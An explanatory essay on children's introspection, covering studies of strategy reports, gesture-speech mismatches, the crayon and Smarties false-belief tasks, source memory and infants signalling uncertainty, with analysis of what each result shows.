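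Perhaps the children could also have reported the shortcut straight away but had not noticed it. Siegler and Araya define "unconscious" as unable to verbalise, and they acknowledge that this definition has limits. The experiment shows that the children did not report the shortcut, but it does not establish that they were unable to. The children also had to explain their method after every sum, and the repeated questions may have helped to produce the correct reports by leading them to pay attention to what they were doing.

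One way to find out would be to give a child an easier way to report right after her first fast answer. Siegler and Crowley did something similar in 1994 for a different purpose, when they had a puppet add numbers in three ways and asked 5-year-olds how smart each way was. Children who did not yet count up from the larger number rated that method much smarter than an invalid one, counting the first number twice, and even slightly smarter than their own usual method. So children can recognise a good method before they use it. Siegler and Stern could have had a puppet do a sum once with the shortcut and once without, then asked the child which way was hers. The same test would have worked for Sto and his cards. If the child chose the shortcut, she knew about it but had not mentioned it in her spoken report.

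### Gestures that do not match the words

Children often gesture while they explain an answer, and their gestures sometimes convey something their words do not. Psychologists call this a gesture-speech mismatch. Church and Goldin-Meadow described it in 1986 in children doing conservation tasks, which test whether a child understands that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. In one task, an adult pours water from an ordinary glass into a taller, thinner one. Five-year-olds typically say the tall glass has more water and show its height with their hands. Siegler and Araya note that some of them also gesture about how wide the glasses are, without mentioning width.

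*Gestures can help children learn mathematics* gives an example in which an adult has spread out one of two rows that have the same number of checkers. A boy says that the top row now has more because "you moved them". Meanwhile, he points to the first checker in the top row and the first in the bottom row, then to the second in each, and so on. He is pairing the checkers off, which is a good way to find out that the rows have the same number.

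Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow extended this work in 1988 to equations such as 3 + 4 + 5 = _ + 5. Many children get these wrong because they take the equals sign to mean "write the total here". Researchers code each child's explanation by identifying the method in the words and the method in the gestures, then comparing the two (Alibali, McNeil and Perrott, 1998, *What Makes Children Change Their Minds*).

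A child solving 4 + 5 + 7 = _ + 7 might explain, "I added the 4 and the 5 and the 7." If she points to the 4, the 5 and the 7 on the left, her words and gestures match, because both correspond to adding the numbers before the equals sign. If she also points to the 7 on the right, there is a mismatch, because her gestures correspond to adding all four numbers.

Her written answer can help show which method she used. The correct answer is 9, but adding the numbers before the equals sign gives 16, and adding all four gives 23. If she wrote 16, she described her method correctly, and she may have pointed to the last 7 only because she had noticed it. If she wrote 23, her gestures are the better guide to her method, and her description of it is wrong.

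In Alibali and colleagues' view, a child who shows a method only in gesture considered that method but did not use it to get the answer. If so, her spoken report can be accurate but leave out another idea she had about the problem. A mismatch therefore differs from an unreported shortcut, where the child names a method she did not use. Even "considered" may be too strong, since a child can point to a number without thinking of adding it.

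Their own experiment suggests that gestures reflect what a child has noticed. They gave four more equations to 51 fourth graders, aged 9 and 10, who had got all six equations wrong. One group saw ordinary equations, another saw the equals sign in red, and the experimenter also told a third group to notice where the equals sign was. Nobody told the children whether their answers were right.

The children who were told to notice the equals sign produced slightly more mismatches afterwards than before, while the other groups produced fewer. They were also the most likely to show a new method in gesture alone, but no more likely than the others to describe one in words. Four weeks later, the groups no longer differed reliably in how much their mismatches had changed. Almost all the new methods were wrong, so the gestures did not reveal a correct solution that the children could not put into words.

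Mismatches are useful to teachers because they help to predict which children will learn. Church and Goldin-Meadow found that children whose gestures referred to the width of the glasses were more likely to benefit from instruction than those who gestured only about height. *Integrating Embodied Cognition and Information Processing* reviews work by Perry and her colleagues with 9- to 12-year-olds, in which both the number and the type of a child's mismatches indicated how ready the child was to learn. A teacher who only listens to the boy with the checkers will think he has no idea why the rows are equal, when his gestures show that he is close to understanding it.

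The boy may still know that he is pairing the checkers and lack the words to say so, since pairing two rows is hard for a young child to describe but easy to show by pointing. This explanation is much harder to rule out here than it was for the shortcut. Siegler and Araya suggest that such gestures may reflect an unconscious understanding, but they also allow that gesture may be a more sensitive measure of what a child is beginning to understand.

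## Preschoolers asked what they were just thinking

When Siegler asked his second graders how they had done a sum, they usually had an answer, even if it was wrong. John Flavell, a psychologist at Stanford University, asked younger children a simpler question. With Frances Green and his wife, Eleanor Flavell, he gave preschoolers something to think about and then asked them what they had just been thinking about. They describe this work mainly in the monograph *Young children's knowledge about thinking* (1995).

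### Two crayons

Stanford University News Service describes one of these tasks. An experimenter lays two crayons at an angle to each other, so that their lengths are hard to compare, and asks a child to pick the longer one. The child picks one and moves to another chair. Within a few seconds, the experimenter asks what the child was thinking about in the first chair.

Children generally did not mention the crayons. When the experimenter asked about each crayon, they often said they had thought about the longer one but not the shorter one. Yet nobody can tell which crayon is longer without considering both, and the researchers had seen the children look from one to the other.

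Unlike the preschoolers, an observer who had heard only the instructions would have correctly said that the child was thinking about two crayons. Weng and the children who used Siegler's shortcut at least gave plausible accounts of what they had done, though wrong ones, while Flavell's preschoolers did not give the plausible account even though it was true.

If the children had been saying yes to please the experimenter, they would have said yes to both crayons. They may have remembered the longer one because it was their answer, without remembering that they had compared it with another. Or they may have taken "Were you thinking about this one?" to mean "Did you think it was this one?", in which case their "no" about the shorter crayon was correct.

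### What preschoolers say about other people's thoughts

The children's answers also depend on what they mean by "thinking", which the researchers explored by asking them about somebody else. In one experiment, Green showed Eleanor Flavell a large pear inside a bottle with a narrow neck and asked how it had got inside. Eleanor said the question was hard, asked for a minute, turned away and posed like Rodin's *Thinker*. Preschoolers who watched this almost always said, correctly, that she was not looking at the pear, touching it or talking about it. Most said she was thinking about it.

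They did much worse when she gave no such signs. In one experiment, 4-year-olds learned about two cartoon thought bubbles, an empty one and one with three asterisks that stood for thoughts. When she then sat facing a blank wall and waited, they usually chose the empty bubble for her, while nearly all adults chose the one with asterisks. Even when she was reading a book or listening to a story through headphones, half or more of the 4- and 5-year-olds said nothing was going on in her mind. Children of 6 to 8 said she was thinking about the story.

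Perhaps preschoolers use "thinking" more narrowly than adults do, to mean puzzling over something hard. A child who uses the word that way might remember looking from one crayon to the other and still deny that she had been thinking about them. The experimenter could test this by asking which crayons she had looked at. If she said both, she remembered the comparison but did not call it thinking.

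A narrow meaning cannot explain all of the results, though. Some children agreed that something was going on in the reader's mind, but said she was thinking about a picnic or something else unrelated to the book. Flavell (1999), in *Cognitive Development*, also reports that preschoolers do not assume that a reader's mind must be "doing something", a phrase that covers much more than puzzling.

Five-year-olds credit people who are awake with too little awareness, but they credit sleepers with too much, so they are not simply saying no to every question about what is in a mind. In one study that Flavell cites, 61% of 5-year-olds said that people who are deeply asleep and not dreaming know that they are asleep, compared with 39% of 7-year-olds, 28% of 8-year-olds and 11% of adults.

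### Noticing, remembering and working it out

According to Flavell, preschoolers report their own thoughts so badly because they are poor at noticing them, remembering them, and inferring what they must have been. An adult who has forgotten what she was thinking can recall that she was choosing between two crayons a few seconds ago and infer that she was thinking about crayons. Preschoolers do not seem to reason like this.

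The failure to infer matters most for judging self-reports in general, because it implies that adults are sometimes right about their thoughts without having observed or remembered them. Suppose that someone remembers what they were thinking with probability *m*. When they don't remember, they work it out correctly with probability *i*. The probability that they answer correctly is then

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *i*.

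If 4-year-olds and adults both remembered 30% of the time, but adults worked out the answer on 90% of the other occasions and children never did, the adults would be right 93% of the time and the children 30%. Adults would seem to know their own minds far better, even though both groups remembered equally well. Adults' memory is presumably better than a 4-year-old's, but the crayon task cannot measure how much better.

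The children's answers about Eleanor support this explanation. Nobody can remember another person's thoughts, so a child who says that a woman reading a book has nothing on her mind has failed to make an inference. A child who cannot infer that the woman is thinking about the book probably cannot infer her own thoughts from what she was doing either. According to Flavell, preschoolers have the same difficulties with their own thoughts as with other people's. Difficulty noticing their own thoughts could also contribute to the difficulty with other people's, since a child who has never noticed her own passing thoughts has little reason to suppose that other people have them.

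But poor inference cannot be the whole explanation, because a child who had noticed and remembered comparing the crayons would not have needed to infer it. Unless she misunderstood the question, a child who answered wrongly had no memory of the comparison and also failed to infer it.

Asking people about thoughts that nobody could guess from the situation would be a purer measure of what they notice and remember. Flavell and colleagues came close to this with a "no think" task, in which people try not to think of anything for a short while and then say whether any thoughts came. An adult may infer that some thought must have come, but nothing in the situation suggests which one. Kvavilashvili and Ford (2022), in *Metamemory for involuntary autobiographical memories and semantic mind‐pops*, report that 30% of 5-year-olds could describe the thoughts that had come to them.

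The experimenter has no clue to what the child was thinking either, so nobody can check the answer. The 5-year-olds who reported no thoughts may also have been claiming to have succeeded, since the adult had asked them not to have any. In the crayon task, the experimenter can check the answer, but only because anyone, including the child, could work out what the child was thinking about.

### Silent speech

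Many adults describe part of their thinking as talking silently to themselves, which psychologists call inner speech. Preschoolers seem largely unaware of any inner speech of their own, and Flavell says they may not even know that people can speak silently.

Preschoolers who say they were not talking to themselves may be right. As an alternative to weak introspection, *Inner Speech*, a review of the research, proposes that young children may not yet have inner speech like an adult's, because talking to oneself takes years to become silent. Fernyhough (2009), in *What can we say about the inner experience of the young child?*, likewise warns that a young child's inner experience may not be comparable to an adult's.

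This objection is strong for inner speech but much weaker for the crayons, because a child has to compare the crayons to solve the problem but doesn't have to use words to do it. To test the reports about inner speech, researchers would need separate evidence that a particular child was speaking silently. Memory errors might provide it, since people who silently name pictures to remember them tend to mix up pictures whose names sound alike. If a child made such mistakes and still denied saying the names to herself, her denial would probably be wrong.

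Psychologists have occasionally asked children about their experience as it happens. The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt has people carry a beeper that goes off at random moments and describe what was in their mind just before each beep. *Inner Speech* mentions a 9-year-old boy who used this method and described a mental image of a hole in his backyard with toys in it. He said the picture had taken quite a while to put together. His report is believable, because experiments have found that complicated images take longer to form than simple ones. But he was one child, several years older than Flavell's preschoolers, and nobody timed that image.

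### Why a thought came

Adults often cannot say why a thought came to them, as with the mother's maiden name that "just came". A young child may not see that there is anything to explain. Flavell said children struggle to understand that one thought triggers another, and he suspected this is partly because they rarely hear adults talk about their own passing thoughts. By contrast, parents do tell children that people feel bad when someone hurts them, and children already know something about feelings at 2 or 3.

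Flavell also guessed that school makes a large difference, because teachers tell children to think harder and ask them how they got an answer. Children who go to school are also older, so an improvement at about 6 or 7 could come from schooling or age. Comparing children just old enough to have started school with others just too young would help to separate the two.

Much of the evidence on this question comes from asking children about other people. Suppose a woman is sitting quietly and suddenly looks sad, though nothing around her has changed. In two studies reported in *Development of Children's Understanding of Connections Between Thinking and Feeling*, 8-year-olds and adults explained such a change by saying that the person had thought of something sad, but 5-year-olds seldom did. The 5-year-olds also tended not to recognise that a sad person is probably thinking sad thoughts, or that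 people may be able to cheer themselves up by thinking of something happy.

A child who does not know that thoughts can change moods will have trouble answering "Why are you sad?" when a thought is the reason. She might blame something in the room or say that she does not know. But these studies show only that she cannot explain someone else's mood this way, and she might still notice a sad thought of her own.

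Some much older children say that a feeling came with no particular thought. *In the moment social experiences and perceptions of children* reports interviews with children with social anxiety disorder as they faced a pre-recorded audience. One 10-year-old quickly described thoughts about being unlikeable. An 8-year-old boy said he was worried about feeling nervous, but answered "no" when asked if he was worried about anything specific. A 12-year-old boy often did not know what he was afraid of. The two boys may have missed a thought, or they may have had no thought to report.

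In Kvavilashvili and Ford's study, interviewers explained to children that memories sometimes come to mind when a person isn't trying to remember anything, gave examples, and asked whether this ever happened to them. The 5-year-olds did better than Flavell's results would suggest.

| Age | Number interviewed | Said it happened to them | Gave an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 27 | 18 |
| 7 | 37 | 29 | 25 |
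| 9 | 35 | 31 | 29 |
| Young adults | 37 | 36 | 35 |

A "yes" is weak evidence because the interviewer had just described the experience. An example from the child's own life is stronger evidence, and about half of all the 5-year-olds gave one. At every age, the examples usually included something in the surroundings that had triggered the memory. But a child could have searched her memory for an example that would suit the interviewer, and nobody was there on the original occasion to check whether the memory had come to mind on its own.

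Separate evidence makes it likely that young children do have such memories. In an experiment that Kvavilashvili and Ford describe, 3½-year-olds visited a laboratory and watched a researcher work a "magic shrinking machine" or a "crazy duplicator". About seven months later they returned and waited with a parent, who had strict instructions not to mention the earlier visit. These children made more remarks related to the machines than children who had never been there, probably because the room reminded them. Their remarks show that they remembered the visit, but don't show whether they knew why it had come to mind.

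Kvavilashvili and Ford have some evidence that, once an adult has described the idea, a 5-year-old can recognise that thoughts come without effort. This is consistent with Flavell's finding that younger children rarely bring up the idea themselves. The evidence also concerns memories triggered by something in the surroundings, which is probably easier to understand than one thought leading to another.

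### Turning a picture in the mind

Flavell acknowledged one exception to the poor reports, an experiment that David Estes published in 1998. According to *Developmental Changes in Mental Rotation*, Estes showed 4-year-olds, 6-year-olds and adults pairs of monkeys and asked whether the two were holding up the same arm. If one monkey is tilted, a good way to tell is to imagine turning it until it lines up with the other, which psychologists call mental rotation.

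Researchers can detect mental rotation from response times because bigger turns take longer. Third and fourth graders mentally rotate a picture at about 143 degrees a second, and adults at about 250. A third grader should therefore need about 0.6 seconds more for a picture lying on its side than for an upright one, and about 1.3 seconds more for one that is upside down. If a child's times do not rise with the angle, she is probably not using mental rotation.

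Only a small proportion of the 4-year-olds had response times that fitted mental rotation. But when Estes asked these children how they had solved the problem, some showed that they were aware of turning the picture in their minds, which nobody had told them to do.

This is better evidence of introspection than anything in the crayon task. Imagining a turn involves no finger or lip movements that the child could have watched, and a 4-year-old is unlikely to have noticed that her answers slowed by a fraction of a second as the angle grew. An inference from the monkey's tilt that she must have turned it in her mind would not explain why the reports matched the response times, because children who did not use rotation saw the same tilted monkeys.

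Correct answers could not have replaced response times in this test. In *Three-Year-Olds Solved a Mental Rotation Task Above Chance Level*, Krüger (2018) trained 3-year-olds in two sessions and tested them in a third. As a group they did better than chance, but their response times did not increase linearly with the angle of rotation. If a child had said "I turned it", a correct answer would not have shown that her report was accurate.

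A 4-year-old may report an imagined turn but not a comparison of crayons, and several differences could explain this. Turning a picture in her mind takes effort and she does it many times, while she compares the crayons once. Siegler's computer program determines how easy a method is to report by multiplying the length of a step by the number of times the child has used it, so both differences would make the turning easier to report. Estes also asked the children how they had solved the problem, so they did not have to decide whether what they had done counted as thinking.

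Adults' wording can affect such reports. In *The Malleability of Children's Mental Rotation Strategies*, McKee, Doyle and Uttal (2025) showed 85 children, aged 4½ to nearly 7, the silhouette of a sea creature and two pictures. One picture would fit the silhouette if the child turned it, and the other was a mirror image. After 21 of these problems, the children saw two of them again and explained their choices. They described rotating the picture in 17% of the explanations and flipping it over in 13%. Flipping always leads to the wrong picture, because it makes the mirror image fit.

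McKee and colleagues then made a new instruction video that used stickers, which have only one sticky side and so cannot go on backwards. A second group of 82 children watched it and took the same test. They mentioned flipping in only 3% of their explanations, but they mentioned rotation no more often than the first group did. The share of missing or unintelligible explanations rose from 19% to 31%.

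McKee and colleagues conclude that the instructions changed how children solved the problems. The scores give some reason to doubt this. If about a tenth of the children had switched from flipping to guessing, they would have gone from getting everything wrong to about half right, which should have raised the average by about 1 point out of 21. Instead, the second group averaged 13.4 and the first 14.4. The second group was about two months younger, which accounts for part of the difference. Still, the sticker video may have changed what the children said more than how they solved the problems.

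Eye movements could help decide between these possibilities. In FIU News' *Even before they can read young children are visualizing letters*, researchers describe using eye-tracking cameras to record where 148 children aged 3 to 7 looked as they matched pictures of objects such as a fire truck. The researchers concluded from the recordings that young children use the same strategies as adults. If children stopped talking about flipping after watching the sticker video, but their eyes moved over the pictures as before, the video would probably have changed only their explanations.

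## Children asked what they used to believe and how they found out

In the crayon task, the experimenter had to infer what the child had been thinking. The unexpected contents task gives firmer evidence, because the child states a belief, finds out that it is false, and then has to say what the belief was. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer published the best-known version in 1987, using a tube that normally holds Smarties, a British chocolate sweet.

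The experimenter shows the child a closed Smarties tube and asks what is in it, and the child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens it to show her that it contains pencils, then puts them back, closes the tube and asks what she thought was in it when she first saw it. According to *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999), about 70% of 3-year-olds say "Pencils", less than 10 seconds after they said "Smarties".

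About 30% of these children are right, whereas about half would be if they were guessing between the two answers. They also do worse than an outside observer, since anyone who had heard the child, or even a stranger who had seen only the tube, would know what she had thought.

Experimenters often ask a second question, about what somebody who has not looked inside will think is in the tube, and the correct answer is again "Smarties". This allows a small outside-observer comparison between the child's answer about herself and her answer about someone else. She should do better on the question about herself if she has privileged access to her own past beliefs, and equally well on both if she works out the two answers in the same way.

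### Her own belief and somebody else's

The first studies to ask both questions had opposite results. Perner and his colleagues found that children did better on the question about themselves, but in 1988 Gopnik and Astington found that they did better on the question about another person.

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled the results of 178 studies of false belief, which included the unexpected contents task and several others. Age made a large difference. If *p* is the proportion of correct answers, their formula for the effect of age is

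ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.09 × age in months − 3.96.

The estimated share of correct answers is about 33% at the third birthday, 50% at 3 years 8 months and 81% at the fifth birthday. Accuracy did not differ reliably between questions about the child's own false belief and questions about someone else's.

Many psychologists took this result as evidence against simulation theory, which holds that children understand other people by imagining being in their place. The version that Wellman and his colleagues considered predicts that children will understand their own minds before other people's. The result fitted better with the rival "theory theory", which holds that children develop a set of ideas about how minds work and apply it to everyone, including themselves. Gopnik concluded that people's knowledge of their own beliefs is theoretical in this sense.

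In the 2001 data, the gap between the two questions appeared to change with age, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Sobel followed this up in *Growing out of your own mind* (2023) with three analyses of the unexpected contents task alone. The first covered 91 papers or datasets, with 244 groups of children and 9,201 data points. The second used only the 37 papers or datasets in which the same children had answered both questions. The third used 1,231 children aged 3 to 5 whom Sobel's own laboratory had tested between 2001 and 2012, nearly all of them with a crayon box that contained birthday candles.

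In all three analyses, the youngest children did better on the question about themselves, and the oldest did better on the question about someone else.

The effect is small. In the first analysis, allowing the gap to change with age explained only about 1% more of the variation in scores. The size of the gap in the third analysis can be estimated from the published coefficients. At the third birthday, about 23% of children would be right about themselves and 17% about another person. At the fifth birthday, the figures would be about 70% and 78%, and the two lines cross at around age 4. (The paper also gives an odds ratio of about 5 in favour of the question about oneself, which sounds like an enormous advantage. But the model counts age from birth, so this is the gap it would predict for a newborn.)

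A gap this small is easy to miss. Sobel drew 10,000 random samples from the 1,231 children in his data, with 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds in each, and only about 11% of the samples showed a significant change in the gap with age. Even with 200 children in each age group, only 44% did. The studies that had asked the same children both questions averaged about 35 children per group, so it isn't surprising that the early ones got conflicting results.

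The order of the questions does not seem to explain the pattern. Sobel's laboratory always asked about the other person first, so younger children could have got that question wrong and then switched their answer for the second. But children who were wrong on the first question switched no more often than children who were right, and in the second analysis the pattern also appeared in groups that had answered the question about themselves first.

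Neither of the simple views predicts this pattern. If children apply the same ideas to everyone, there should be no gap at any age. If they know their own minds first and use that knowledge to understand other people, the gap at 3 makes sense, but they should not do worse on questions about themselves at 5.

Sobel suggests that 3-year-olds may have some privileged access to their own beliefs. Their better performance on the question about themselves is weak evidence of this, because each child had said "crayons" aloud a minute earlier, while nobody had answered for the absent person. A few children may have remembered the word, and another child in the room could have remembered it just as well. A fairer comparison would ask the second question about a playmate who had also said "crayons" before the box was opened. In any case, roughly three-quarters of children at this age get the question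 about themselves wrong.

He suggests that for older children the question about themselves has become a memory test, made harder by hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one knew before learning the answer. He cites a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which preschoolers who showed more hindsight bias did worse on sets of false-belief tasks that included questions about themselves. Hindsight bias was not significantly linked to performance on a set that asked only about other people. His explanation also requires hindsight bias to be stronger at 4 than at 3, but the evidence for this is thin because the differences between the ages were marginal or not significant.

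Older children may also have a shortcut for the question about other people. Gonzales (2015), in *The Role of Introspection in Children's Developing Theory of Mind*, describes experiments by Fabricius and colleagues in which the adult takes the pencils out of the Smarties tube and puts Smarties in. A newcomer will now think it contains Smarties, and will be right. Many 4- and 5-year-olds who pass the usual task say the newcomer will think it contains pencils. They seem to reason that he hasn't looked, so he doesn't know, so he will get it wrong. In the usual task, that rule gives the correct answer even if the child has no idea what the newcomer believes. A child could also apply it to her own earlier belief, but she would first have to recall that she had not yet looked.

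### Whether the child has forgotten

The simplest explanation of the 3-year-olds' mistake is that they have forgotten what they believed. It would be odd for them to forget a belief within 10 seconds, since they can remember outings from months ago. But Barreau and Morton propose that a young child keeps only one record of what is in the tube, so "pencils" overwrites "Smarties". On their account, an older child can keep both, marking one as what she thought and the other as what she saw. An adult who lost the first record could still infer that she had expected Smarties. As in Flavell's experiments, young children do not seem to make that inference.

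To test this account, they designed a task that would let the child store the first belief before she learned the truth. They gave it to 30 nursery children aged between 3 years 2 months and 4 years 6 months. Each child said there were Smarties in the tube. The experimenter emptied the tube into a bag without letting the child see the contents, showed her that the tube was empty, and put it away. The child now said there were Smarties in the bag. The experimenter then opened the bag, which contained marbles.

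The child then had to say first what she had thought was in the bag and then what she had thought was in the tube. Ten of the 30 children were right about the bag, which is the usual rate, but 18 were right about the tube.

The tube's appearance doesn't seem to help children much, even though it suggests Smarties and a bag could hold anything. Children see the same tube in the ordinary task and do no better than these children did with the bag. They may instead have found it easier to say "Smarties" because the tube was empty by then, so there were no other contents to name. Wellman and colleagues found a similar improvement across false-belief tasks in general. At an age when half of children answer correctly with the real object still present, 68% do so when it is gone. Children may therefore remember their earlier belief but have trouble reporting it when they can see the real contents.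 In that case, the usual task underestimates what children remember, whether or not the belief needs a separate record.

When the experimenter repeated the task a week later, 18 of the 30 children expected the Smarties tube to contain marbles, but this time it held a pencil. The published counts imply that at least nine of those 18 later said, correctly, that they had expected marbles. Neither the children nor an observer who had missed the first visit could have inferred this from the tube or the pencil. The children must have remembered something, although it may have been the marbles from the week before rather than their belief.

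Experiments by Freeman and Lacohee, which Barreau and Morton review, used a picture as a reminder. After a child said the tube held Smarties, she chose a picture of Smarties and posted it in a box. The experimenter then showed her the pencils inside the tube and asked what she had thought was in it when she posted her picture. With this reminder, 86% of children answered correctly.

Posting real Smarties raised the success rate only from 30% to 44%, even though children remembered equally well what they had posted. This suggests that children who posted a picture did not succeed just by remembering it and naming what was in it, without remembering their belief. In one version, the children were allowed to eat the sweets, and some insisted while eating them that they had thought the tube contained pencils.

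Memory explains only part of the difficulty. Children of the same age find the question about another person about as hard, even though it does not require them to remember a belief. Something else must make both questions hard, such as a weak grasp of the idea that a belief can be false, or trouble setting aside what they now know.

### Whether she misunderstood or was embarrassed

A 3-year-old may hear "What did you think was in the tube?" as "What is in the tube?", and "Pencils" is the right answer to that question. Several researchers have instead asked children what they *said* was in the tube, but the children did no better.

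That result also weakens the case that children fail at introspection. A child could report what she had said without knowing anything about her own mind, because speech is a public event. The children Piaget studied similarly misdescribed a ping-pong ball rolling in front of them.

Barreau and Morton found a different kind of confusion. Eight of their 30 children mixed up what they had first thought was in the bag with what was really in it. A few seconds after seeing the marbles, they said that they had thought the bag held marbles and that it really held Smarties. These children had kept both answers but could not tell which went with which question. Other researchers normally exclude children who are wrong about what is in the box, because they consider them too confused to test. They may therefore lose some children who do remember their earlier belief.

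Seven of those eight children were right when the experimenter asked about the tube, compared with only 2 of the 12 who had given the same answer, usually "marbles", to both questions about the bag. The same wrong answer about a past belief can therefore come from a child who remembers the belief but misplaces it, or from one who may have forgotten it.

A third possible explanation, embarrassment, fits the evidence poorly. A child who has just made a mistake in front of an adult might say she thought there were pencils to avoid admitting it. But embarrassment should make 3-year-olds worse at reporting their own mistakes than at predicting somebody else's, and they are slightly better. It also would not explain why posting a picture helps so much, or why children admit they were wrong about the tube just after denying they were wrong about the bag.

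The evidence is less clear for 4- and 5-year-olds, who do slightly worse on the question about themselves. Some may remember what they thought but not want to admit it. Hindsight bias and embarrassment would lead children to give the same answer. An experimenter could tell the two apart by having a puppet make the same mistake first and laugh about it. This should help a child who is embarrassed but not one who has lost track of what she thought.

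### How she found out

Researchers can also ask a child where a belief came from. This is a question about a cause, since she believes there is an egg in the drawer either because she saw it there or because somebody told her. Most causes of a belief are hard to check, but this one is easy because the experimenter decides how each child finds out.

In 1988, Gopnik and Graf had children aged 3, 4 and 5 find out what was in a drawer by seeing the object, hearing from an adult what it was, or working it out from a clue. They then asked the children how they knew. The 3-year-olds often could not say, although they knew what was in the drawer, and the 5-year-olds did much better.

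O'Neill and Gopnik obtained a similar result in 1991 with objects hidden in a toy tunnel. The child felt the object, looked at it or was told what it was. According to Matsui et al.'s (2006) summary, 3-year-olds could identify the object but generally could not explain how they knew what it was. In the terms that Nisbett and Wilson use for adults, the children could report the product but not the process. Yet a child who felt the object had put a hand into the tunnel only a moment earlier, and anyone watching could have reported it.

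A small child may hear "How do you know?" as a challenge and answer "Because it is", or take it as a request for a reason, much as some of Piaget's boys did with "why". Misunderstanding this question cannot fully explain children's mistakes, though, because they make similar ones in quite different tasks.

A child may also use information about sources that she cannot report. Matsui et al. distinguish the ability to decide what to believe from the ability to say how one came to believe it. A 3-year-old might trust what she has seen over what somebody tells her, but be unable to say afterwards which she relied on. This would resemble the second graders who used Siegler's shortcut before they could describe it. A child's wrong answer about a source is therefore poor evidence that the source did not influence her belief.

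### "I always knew that"

Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett (1994) taught 4- and 5-year-olds something new, then asked them how long they had known it. Many of the children, especially the younger ones, said they had known it for a long time.

The children may have claimed that they already knew because they wanted to seem clever. They may also have misunderstood the question, since words like "yesterday" and "a long time ago" are hard for preschoolers.

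To test whether trouble with time words explained the mistake, Taylor's group and later researchers asked children when an ordinary physical event had happened. Depending on the wording, preschoolers' performance ranged from chance to nearly perfect, so questions about time are part of the difficulty. But overall, children seem to find it harder to recognise that they have just learned something than that something has just happened, so trouble with time words cannot explain the whole mistake. Showing off might explain the rest, because children could look clever for having long known a fact but not for having seen an event earlier.

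Older preschoolers can do better when the lesson is memorable. In *I Remember When You Taught Me That!*, researchers staged two lively learning events for sixty 4- and 5-year-olds. Several days later, the children answered questions about facts from the events, said whether they remembered the moment they learned each one, and recalled what had happened. Most could accurately say how they had learned at least some of the facts.

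The result shows that children of the age Taylor studied can sometimes identify the occasion on which they learned something, even days later. But "at least some" is a modest standard, and an interactive lesson with unfamiliar adults is more memorable than a new fact mentioned in passing. Whether children can trace their knowledge this way seems to depend on how well they remember the occasion, and remembering an event is different from observing a belief being formed.

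### Whether she knows now

Children might be better at reporting what they know now than what they used to believe. In one kind of experiment, a child looks into one box but not another, and says whether she knows what is in each. She also answers the same questions about another person who has looked into only one of them.

Gonzales reviews four studies of this kind from 1988 to 1990. Two found that 3- and 4-year-olds did better on questions about themselves than on questions about other people, and two found no difference. He argues that Pillow's scoring method could have hidden a difference in one of the latter two.

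Suppose a child always knows whether she herself knows what is in a box, but guesses yes or no at random when asked whether another person knows. If the researcher gives one mark for getting both questions about herself right and another for getting both questions about the other person right, she will always earn the first mark and will earn the second a quarter of the time. Pillow instead paired one question about the child with one about the other person from the same trial. Scored that way, she has a 50% chance of earning each mark, and the scores no longer show that she does better on questions about herself.

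This argument does not apply to the other study that found no difference, by Pratt and Bryant, which kept the questions about each person together. Gonzales suggests that the study's warm-up questions taught children that one person always had what the other lacked, so they could work out what the other person knew by reversing their own answer. That may be right, but it is a guess made after the results were known.

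He therefore ran two new studies, with 66 and 43 children. In both, 3- and 4-year-olds found questions about another person harder than questions about themselves. In the first study, 5-year-olds answered nearly all questions of both kinds correctly. The second study began with practice trials to make sure the children understood the form of the question, so confusion about the wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

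A child can answer "Do you know what is in the box?" by trying to name the thing and noticing whether an answer comes to mind. She cannot do that for anyone else, so it gives her an advantage over an observer. But the same method misleads her about the past. If she tries it when the experimenter asks what she used to think was in the Smarties tube, the answer that comes to mind is "pencils". If she tries it on a fact she learned five minutes ago, the fact comes to mind as readily as one she has known for a year. The psychologist Paul Harris, whom Sobel quotes, has similarly proposed that people may have privileged access only to beliefs they still take to be true, and have to reconstruct the ones they have given up.

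## Toddlers who signal that they do not know

A child who notices that no answer comes to mind is monitoring her certainty, which means she is sensitive to how likely she is to be right. Children can show this by asking for help, skipping a question or pointing to a picture, so researchers can look for it in children too young to describe their thinking.

### Asking a parent for help

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, tested 80 infants aged about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, concealed both behind a curtain for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds, then asked the infant to point to the box with the toy. On other trials the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could only guess.

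Half of the infants first learned that they could get help. In two practice trials with the toy hidden out of sight, the experimenter ignored the infant's pointing, and the parent waited for eye contact before pushing the correct box forward. The other 40 infants had the same practice, except that the experimenter pushed the box forward and the parent did nothing.

In the test, the taught infants asked for help more often when they had not seen the hiding and after longer delays. When they pointed, they chose the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the untaught infants. They made fewer wrong choices than the untaught infants but about as many right ones. Goupil and colleagues take this as a sign that the taught infants asked for help when they would otherwise have made a mistake.

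The 10-point gain is larger than we would expect if infants only sensed that they had forgotten. With two boxes, an infant who guesses is right half the time, so asking instead of guessing removes as many right choices as wrong ones. Each infant completed about 8 trials, and those in the taught group asked for help on about 1.4 of them. An untaught infant gets about 4.5 out of 8 right, or 56%. If she asked for help instead of making 1.4 guesses, she would get 3.8 out of 6.6 right, or just over 57%.

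The rest of the gain must come from something else. Infants may sometimes sense that they are about to choose the wrong box, and Goupil and Kouider (2016) conclude in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* that infants can detect their own errors from about 12 months. But the taught group may have remembered better because the game with their parent held their attention, or chance may have widened the gap. The link between asking and difficulty is therefore better evidence than the gain in accuracy, although it comes from only 21 infants.

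Fourteen of the 40 infants in the taught group never asked for help, and they were right 56% of the time, the same as the untaught group. They may have felt sure of themselves or not understood that help was available. Goupil and colleagues left out 51 other infants, 21 of them because they would not point at the boxes during practice.

### Choosing a face

Preschoolers can report their certainty by pointing to pictures. Lyons and Ghetti (2012), in *I Don't Want to Pick! Introspection on Uncertainty Supports Early Strategic Behavior*, tested 88 children aged 3, 4 and 5. The children looked at ambiguous drawings and pointed to the one that showed, for example, a cup (UC Davis, *'I don't want to pick!' Preschoolers know when they aren't sure*). They then pointed to a confident or doubtful face to show how sure they were.

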